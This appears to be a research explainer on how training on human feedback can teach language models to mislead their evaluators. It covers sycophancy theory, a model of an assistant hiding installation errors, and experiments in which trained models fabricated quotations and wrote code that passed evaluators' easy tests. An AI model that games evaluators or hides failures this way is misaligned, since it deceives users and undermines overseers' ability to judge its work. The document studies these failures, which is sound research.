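# Do language models trained on human feedback learn to mislead their evaluators?

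## How training on human feedback works, and two explanations of misleading answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. Developers use it to teach qualities that are easier to recognize than to define, such as clarity or a helpful tone. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

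Training on human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. A model could therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Whether this happens, and why, has to be tested by experiment. One possible explanation is that persuasive errors become more common simply because they score well. Another is that the model forms an internal representation of its evaluator, which might influence what it writes.

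### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, and at that stage it continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with text about a senator, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The later stages that turn such a model into an assistant are called post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of them.

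Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-documented early method for training assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to a range of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The later stages of training started from the resulting model.

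The contractors then compared outputs. For each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks up into pairs (nine responses give 36 of them). From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two of them predicts which response a person would choose:

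P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of two points to 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same formula to train game-playing and robotic agents, and compared it to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings estimates who is likely to win. The comparisons record which answer people chose, but not separately which answer was true.

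In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to read these responses. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this step had no human labels.

The algorithm does not maximize the reward model's score alone. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

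adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes a particular answer once in 1,000 tries and the policy writes it once in 10. The ratio of the two probabilities is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points of reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

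Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the samples on which the reward model trained, where its scores have some basis. But the penalty depends only on how much more probable an answer has become, not on whether it is true. If the starting model already makes a certain error 30% of the time, raising that to 90% adds about 0.11 points to the penalty in the example above. The penalty therefore guards against gibberish better than it guards against confident statements of an error the starting model already makes.

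Developers have since changed this recipe in two ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a variant that trains directly on the comparisons, without the reinforcement learning step, though any mistakes people made in them remain in the data. Developers also now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a suite of software tests, supplies the reward in place of a preference. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside this newer method and instruction tuning. Some of the most direct evidence on how models respond to a grader (any automatic evaluator, whether a reward model, an AI judge or a test suite) comes from training with verifiable rewards, and it applies to RLHF only by analogy.

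### Correctness, human approval and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for the same output. Correctness (R*) is whether the output is right. Human approval (R^human) is whether a person judges it right, usually under a time limit. Training reward (R^train) is the score the model is trained to increase, which in RLHF normally comes from the reward model.

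An invented example shows how they can differ. A tenant gives a model a 40-page lease and asks whether she may leave early. Clause 3 fixes the term at two years, but clause 14 lets her leave with three months' notice, so the right answer is yes. An evaluator has three minutes to judge each of three responses.

| Response | Correctness | Human approval | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, on three months' notice, under clause 14." | right | approved | 0.4 |
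| B: "No", with an accurate quotation from clause 3 and a clear argument from it | wrong | approved | 1.3 |
| C: "No", with six headed paragraphs and a quotation from a clause that does not exist | wrong | rejected | 1.9 |

The evaluator looks up clause 3, finds the quotation accurate, and approves B. She can't find the clause that C quotes, so she rejects C. The reward model still scores C highly, because people tended to prefer long, orderly answers in its training data.

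The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right, which is one in two in the example. It is needed alongside the approval rate because approval can rise simply because answers have improved. A rise in the false positive rate means that the evaluator catches a smaller share of the remaining errors.

If training shifts probability from A to C, the training reward rises but human approval falls, and people reviewing the finished model would probably notice. A shift from A to B also raises the training reward, but approval stays the same and the model becomes less accurate. Both are cases of reward hacking, which means gaining training reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal. Wen and colleagues argue that most earlier research examined failures like C, which do less harm because people can recognize the output as bad and reject it. They study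 shifts toward B that no developer wants, which they call unintended sophistry.

Both explanations rest on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Before training on human feedback, a model's longer answers may well be its more careful ones, so a reward model that gives credit for length will predict people's choices fairly well. Once training increases length for its own sake, length becomes a weaker sign of care. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF a proxy at best and lists length bias among the known difficulties.

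In InstructGPT, the proxy was imprecise from the start. Its contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training data about 70% of the time. Some of that disagreement surely reflects taste rather than error. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training but asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models.

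The three scores need not diverge. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This comparison covers the imitation and RLHF steps together, and it counts only the fabrications that contractors noticed. Still, the same pipeline roughly halved detected fabrications, which is a real improvement.

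### Early cases

Before anyone applied the method to chatbots, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced work by Christiano and colleagues, described a clear early case of an agent winning approval it had not earned. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people compared short video clips of its attempts. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI wrote that the system can lead to policies that "trick the evaluators", and fixed this instance by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

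Christiano and colleagues reported a different kind of failure in the video game Pong. In this experiment, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher game score. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The learned reward did not match the game's real score, but a person watching could have seen that the play was poor, and new comparisons during training would correct the problem. With the robot hand, the viewer approved of incorrect behavior and would have been fooled again by each new clip, so correcting it required changing what the viewer could see.

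A possible parallel soon appeared in language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarize articles and found that they copied whole sentences from the source while skipping the preamble. Contractors rated these summaries very highly. The researchers suggested, only as a possibility, that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb that the contractors relied on.

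### Two explanations

The robot hand's policy can learn to mislead a viewer without holding any information about the viewer. Early in training, the hand moves mostly at random. In some clips it passes in front of the object, and the viewer mistakes this for a grasp and prefers those clips. The learned reward is then higher for that position, so the algorithm makes it more common. Natural selection similarly produces moths whose coloring suits the eyesight of birds, without the moths needing any concept of a bird.

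The training-pressure explanation is that misleading outputs became more common because they scored higher. It doesn't require the model to represent the evaluator. In the lease example, evaluators and reward models would have given high scores to arguments like B's, and the model would have acquired a habit of quoting a real clause and arguing from it, whoever is reading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, acknowledges that a policy can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. Its example is an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling and hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

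In the evaluator-modeling explanation, the model also represents what its evaluator believes, checks or rewards, and this representation helps cause the misleading output. In the lease example, the model would represent that a reader with three minutes will look up a quoted clause and check nothing else, and it would write B partly because of that representation. It would answer differently if the reader were likely to check the whole document.

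The two explanations predict the same outputs as long as the evaluator stays the same, so counting misleading answers can't show which one is correct. Their predictions differ when the evaluator changes. If the model has learned a fixed habit, its errors should correspond to the particular mistakes that past evaluators made, and they should persist under a new evaluator until further training removes them. If the model represents its evaluator, it could adjust immediately, and it could pass checks in ways that its training never rewarded.

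### Three tests

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question on behalf of different evaluators, such as the lease question for a hurried clerk and again for a property lawyer, and compare the answers. If the answers don't differ, training pressure is enough to explain the errors. If they do, the model is using information about the reader, though it may only have learned to associate the word "lawyer" with careful answers, without any representation of what lawyers check.

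In a second test, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the evaluator is, for example, lenient or strict. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when writing its answer. The evaluator-modeling explanation requires that the information affect the answer. To test this, researchers strengthen or suppress the model's representation of the evaluator while the model runs, a technique called steering, and check whether the answer changes.

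The third test, on which Højmark and colleagues base their method, changes only what the model believes about its evaluator. Here, "believes" means only that the model treats something as true in what it writes and does. Suppose a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, and currently believes that its reward depends on certain software tests. It may put a lot of effort into making those tests pass, but should turn its effort elsewhere once it believes that they no longer count. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which behavior depends on such beliefs.

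The word "only" is hard to test because a model that believes its grader prefers one style of code, and adopts that style, may be serving the grader or may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and they encountered it in preliminary experiments. Their remedy is to give the model two opposed beliefs at once, for instance that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the other, and then swap the preferences. If the model chooses the style it believes the grader prefers both before and after the swap, a wish to serve users doesn't explain its choice. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but the model might disbelieve the statement, or recognize it as a test and respond to that.

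A fairly simple association could explain a changed answer in the first test, but a changed answer in the third, with the opposing belief in place, is hard to explain unless the model represents its grader in some form.

### Where the explanations overlap

Sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user's view at the expense of accuracy, complicates the first test. If the tenant writes that she is sure the lease binds her for two years and the model echoes her opinion, it must have extracted that opinion from her message. Every case of this kind therefore involves some representation of the user, and the answer will change when the stated opinion changes. But the grader is usually not in the conversation, and a model can learn to agree with stated opinions because raters preferred agreement, without representing raters, reward models or training.

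When a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the user whose opinion the model echoes is also its evaluator. Even then, evidence that the model represents what the user thinks does not establish that it also represents what earns a good rating.

The other complication is that training itself may teach a model to represent its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues argue that keeping track of what a grader wants scores well in many environments, so continued reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find this general strategy and rely on it. If they are right, the two explanations describe stages of one process, and a single model may show both. They also expect reward-seeking to vary with context. A model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. The tests can therefore settle only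 whether, for a given model and kind of task, a representation of the evaluator contributes to the misleading answer or the habit alone is enough to produce it.

In both explanations, "misleading" describes an output's effect on a reader, not the model's intent. The robot hand misled its viewers in this sense. Even if a model's representation of the evaluator demonstrably shapes an answer, that doesn't show that the model aims to create a false belief. The model may have no better answer available and may treat the persuasive one as true. Ouyang and colleagues faced this limit when they chose what to measure. They reasoned that assessing honesty requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and they could not read its beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true.

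## What theory predicts when approval is optimized

Training on human feedback makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the model represents about its evaluator. If the training works perfectly, mathematical models can predict which behaviors will spread. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive what happens when evaluators read the whole answer but prefer answers that agree with the user. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who have no such bias but see only part of what the system did.

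### How optimization changes the mix of answers

Shapira and colleagues write the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty as

expected reward − (1/β) · KL divergence from the base model

The base model is the model RLHF starts from, and β measures optimization pressure. This β is the reciprocal of the β in the InstructGPT formula, so a large β here means a weak penalty.

Suppose training finds the best possible policy under this formula. Moving a sliver of probability from one response to another then can't improve the total. That condition holds only if the reward minus (1/β) · log(π/π_base) comes out the same for every response, and rearranging it gives

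π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response scores a point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 2. A response that the base model would never write still has a probability of zero after training.

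Now take any feature of a response that can be put as a number, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user, and call it g. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the change in its average:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's responses and is positive when g and the weight tend to be high together. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger weights, whether or not anyone wanted the behavior or noticed it while rating.

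Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys. On such a prompt, sort the base model's responses into those that agree and those that correct. If p is the share that agree, the theorem becomes

change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones.

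### A worked example

In one of the paper's sample prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing response scores 1, and every correction scores 0. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1, and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7, or about 1.52. The change is 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, so the agreement rate rises from 30% to 54%. The table also includes cases where the pressure is stronger, corrections score higher, or the model starts at 1% agreement.

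| Agreement before training | Which responses score one point more | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | agreeing | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 30% | correcting | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | agreeing | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |

The same optimization spreads the error in the top row and nearly eliminates it in the middle row. Whether the error spreads or shrinks depends entirely on the reward, and nothing in the procedure itself favors flattery.

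In the bottom row, the base model's confidence partly protects it from the amplification. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when the model agrees 30% of the time but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification is effectively eliminated when the model is confident regardless of the user's stance.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting odds. At β = 1, the rare error still becomes nearly three times as common. A penalty strength of 0.1, the value in the earlier InstructGPT arithmetic, corresponds to β = 10, and perfect optimization at that pressure would take the model from 1% agreement to more than 99%. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. But if the base model ever makes the error, its confidence only raises the optimization pressure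 required to make the error common.

Averages can also mislead, because the exponential weight counts the highest-scoring responses most. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the change reverses as pressure increases. In a numerical version of their case, every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0, but 5% are so well written that they score 4. Agreement scores only 0.2 on average, so a developer who checked only average scores would expect optimization to reduce it. Agreement does fall at first, from 30% to 26% at β = 0.5, but then rises to 37% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 2. Almost all of that 90% comes from the few well-written wrong answers.

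Best-of-N, which draws N responses from a fixed model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, has a similar formula. For any response, let U be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. The response beats N − 1 rivals with probability U^(N−1), and from this it follows that

average g under best-of-N − average g before = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This formula is exact because best-of-N involves no training that might fall short of the optimum. U depends only on the ranking, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 10. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. A model that agrees 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time with N = 4 and 99.7% with N = 16. A model that starts at 1% would reach 4% with N = 4 and 15% with N = 16.

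### From raters' choices to a biased reward

Under the formula that turns comparisons into scores, the one-point gap in the example results when raters prefer the agreeing response to the correction 73% of the time. This moderate bias more than doubles the error rate at β = 2.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can reveal this bias. Shapira and colleagues measure it by taking the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each such pair, then averaging over all the pairs. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% preference, about 1 at 73% and about −1 at 27%. If raters' choices fit the scoring formula and there are enough of them, this average equals the average reward gap between agreement and correction. A biased set of comparisons then produces a biased reward even when the reward model learns its data perfectly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language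 Models* found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views, which suggests that real comparisons are biased toward agreement.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that 85% of agreeing responses are pleasant and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other 15% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 55% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.16, so its average reward is lower than that of corrections. Very weak optimization would therefore make agreement less common. But at β = 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 40% of responses, because training would nearly eliminate the fawning answers and make the pleasant ones more common.

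Raters' choices may also fail to fit the scoring formula. For instance, they might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues show that the bias still carries over to the reward if it is large compared with the formula's average error. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points could cancel a bias of at most about 0.22 points. If the bias is too small relative to the error, its sign can flip. In the paper's example with four responses, the raters' bias favors agreement by 0.32, but the learned reward slightly favors correction.

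A rater who likes to see users supported may reward one answer for affirming a claim and another for denying it, depending on what each user wrote. Because this bias favors the user's view rather than one side of an argument, a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach a model to agree with users.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may find supportive answers kinder even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and approve of what they think is true. If shared belief matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person almost certainly shares the prompt's misconceptions. The researchers conjecture that such training produces more sycophantic models than training with independent raters, but they report no experiment on it. It would be fairly simple to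 test this by collecting two sets of ratings for the same answers, one from the people who wrote the prompts and one from strangers. The strangers' ratings would probably still favor common misconceptions, since many strangers hold them too.

Another result of the theory is a remedy that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. In the worked example, the right penalty is one point, which holds agreement at 30%. The penalty prevents the increase but doesn't correct the errors that the base model already made. It also requires an automatic detector of agreement, and according to the paper, a model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

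### The test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favor agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

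Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply. Because the reward favored correction on most prompts, the theory predicts that mild optimization would reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

The researchers next divided the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N increased, the model's sycophancy rate rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, so the sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change.

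Part of this result follows from the mathematics, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the winning responses. The more informative finding is that a gap measured on responses written to specification also predicted how another model's ordinary answers fared. This was not guaranteed, because the ordinary answers could have differed in other ways that affected the score more.

The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The two instructions probably changed both the tone and the content of the responses, and a reward model may score warm or confident responses higher. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts also vary in quality. One of the paper's examples asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly a factual error.

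They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF training than before. This fits the theory, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish that a biased reward was the cause. The theorems also assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, whereas real training also exploits chance errors in the reward model, an effect measured in experiments on over-optimization. The theory identifies one way sycophancy can grow, but doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy in any deployed model arose that way.

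### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The raters in that analysis preferred the wrong answer even though they could see everything relevant. Lang and colleagues instead model an unbiased evaluator who sees only part of what happens. In their model, a system carries out a task and observes every state the task passes through, while the evaluator sees only a trace of those states, such as a log file. From the log she forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. She tends to prefer the log with the higher expected value under that belief, with some random variation in her choices.

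Standard RLHF treats an evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value, which is the value she would assign on average, given her beliefs. The same holds for Direct Preference Optimization, because its comparisons come from the same evaluator.

The gap between appearance and reality has two components. The overestimation error is the amount by which events look better than they are, and it counts as zero when they look worse. The underestimation error is the amount by which they look worse than they are. Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best:

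- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises the average overestimation error and has a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the policy lowers the average underestimation error but has a lower true value. It pays a real cost to make a good impression.

Their main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines the log. If RLHF then selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows because apparent value minus true value always equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The selected policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*,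 restate the result as an inequality in which the extra error in the policy's favor is at least as large as the true value it gives up.

### The hidden error message

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points, and a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r points, where r is the extra penalty because the user dislikes concealment.

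After a visible failure, the evaluator assigns a total of 1 − 5 = −4. After a hidden one, she sees a log that mentions only the drivers. She may suspect a concealed failure, and call the probability she gives this p_H. Otherwise she assumes that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers, which would be worth 1 point. Her expected value for this log is therefore

1 − p_H · (5 + r)

Hiding the failure looks better than showing it whenever this is above −4, or equivalently when p_H is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who thinks concealment is a little more likely than not will still train the assistant to conceal.

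The next table assumes r = 1 and an installation that succeeds half the time.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value if p_H = 50% | Apparent value if p_H = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although its true value is half a point lower than that of the policy that shows them. This is deceptive inflation, with evaluators overestimating the selected policy's value by 1.5 points on average. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that shows errors.

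But more suspicion isn't always better. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the assistant should install the drivers and stop. That choice looks like a concealed failure to an evaluator with 90% suspicion. The policy with the highest apparent value attempts the installation anyway and displays the probable error, which shows that nothing was hidden. This policy, an example of overjustification, has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

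In another example, the assistant can install a package called NumPy. The best policy uses a setting that reports errors but leaves no message after a success. A longer log would confirm the success, but the user would rather not see it. With the payoffs from the paper's experiments and a 50% chance that the installation succeeds, training doesn't lead to the best policy, however much the evaluator trusts a silent log. An evaluator who thinks a silent log has less than a 30% chance of meaning success will train the assistant to produce the long log. Above 30%, training favors skipping the installation, which leaves a log that looks the same as a quiet success.

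Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator and then computing the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the assistant's behavior changed at the predicted threshold. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings tried. These environments have only a few states and involve no language model, so the agreement shows little beyond the algebra being correct.

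The researchers also tried a version of RLHF given the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four settings where the standard method had failed, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the learned policy still hid errors. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal how the user valued the two.

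The model assumes an evaluator who weighs probabilities better than most people do but whose beliefs never change. Someone who discovered the suppressed messages would probably become more suspicious, and once her suspicion passed 83%, hiding them would no longer be an advantage. If the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, apparent and true value are equal. The failures therefore require an evaluator who doesn't know what the system tends to do when she isn't looking, which describes most people who rate a chatbot's answers.

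The theory also leaves out later consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this kind of limited view from the problem of people mispredicting how an answer will affect them after the conversation ends.

### What the optimum leaves undecided

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive because it fits a philosophical definition of deception, the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require intent, and their equations don't include any. In some of their other examples, the policy with the highest apparent value is worse than it looks but still the best available. In others, it is better than it looks but not the best. They infer that RLHF selects for apparent value rather than for misleadingness in itself, so it favors a false impression only where that impression raises apparent value.

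The only beliefs in this mathematics are the evaluator's, and they affect training only through her choices. The assistant that hides errors could be a table with one entry for each situation, including "after installing the drivers, attempt CUDA and discard the messages". Shapira and colleagues' formula likewise gives only the probabilities of responses. A model that has learned to echo opinions and one that reasons about what raters like would both satisfy the formula if they gave the same answers equally often.

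The reweighting formula also applies to each prompt separately, so the optimal policy gives the hurried clerk and the property lawyer different answers whenever training rewarded different answers for each. The formula gives no prediction for an evaluator whose preferences never affected the training reward.

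## Experiments in which people judged the answers

The theory shows how optimizing for approval can spread convincing errors, but not how often this happens with real models and people. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained small language models on three different rewards and paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. Other researchers later found serious problems in part of the experiment, so interpreting its figures requires knowing how the training worked.

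### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, with examples from the QuALITY dataset. Each example has a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), a question and four possible answers. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had decided which answer was right. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

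The second task came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and each test ran the program on one input and compared the output with the expected one.

For the reading task, the researchers started from Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate 531 sample answers and arguments. For programming they did the same with Deepseek-Coder-7B and about 2,100 reference solutions. Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

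- The task-specific reward for reading came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
- The general reward for reading came from a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the largest number of the starting model's programs could pass.

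The programming reward imitated what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The evaluators' verdicts therefore tracked whether a program worked on easy inputs more closely than whether it was fully correct.

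The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and kept 35 after a round of practice. For the programming task, they hired 20 computer science or electronic engineering students and kept 10. They dismissed people who were careless, cheated, or agreed with any argument the model produced, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to mislead than average.

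Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage, which they could see on the screen. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish roughly a fifth of a typical passage in that time. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts. None of them saw the same question twice or knew which model had written an answer. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

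### More approval, about the same correctness

The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, while all the human measures changed considerably.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
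| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers. They would have done better by tossing a coin. (An evaluator who chose "unsure" about a correct answer counted as wrong, which makes this figure somewhat harsh.)

The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise one model's errors might have come from harder questions. Each rate is therefore based on roughly 100 questions.

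The approval and error rates together show whether the additional approvals went to right or wrong answers, because accepting one more wrong answer raises both rates, whereas accepting one more right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness had stayed constant, nearly all of the 14.3 additional points in programming would have gone to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers would account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, the arguments became a worse guide to both right and wrong answers, as approvals of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 4.8.

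After the model was trained, 71% and 76% of evaluators made more errors in the two reading settings, and 90% did in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, where ten people took part and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value in the reading settings was 0.003.

The evaluators also tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions from both versions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those from before training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

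### How the wrong answers convinced people

In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer and backed it with what looked like quotations about the economic returns of open access in Britain and Australia. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

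The trained model was also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and finished by arguing for the other, which revealed the error. After training, the arguments mostly stuck to one side, and their remaining flaws were subtler, such as a mistaken claim about cause and effect. If a model stops contradicting itself without improving its answers, evaluators lose one of the easier ways to spot its errors.

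In programming, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 33%. Evaluators still noticed the mistake in the starting model's program, a missing condition, because the program was clearly structured. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they tried three tests instead and accepted it when all three passed.

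Such programs were common enough to affect measurements of the code. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as trying to read an item at a position that doesn't exist in a list.

### Passing simple tests or predicting evaluators

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to "predict and hack" the tests that people write. That would support the evaluator-modeling explanation, because the evaluators' own tests never appeared in training.

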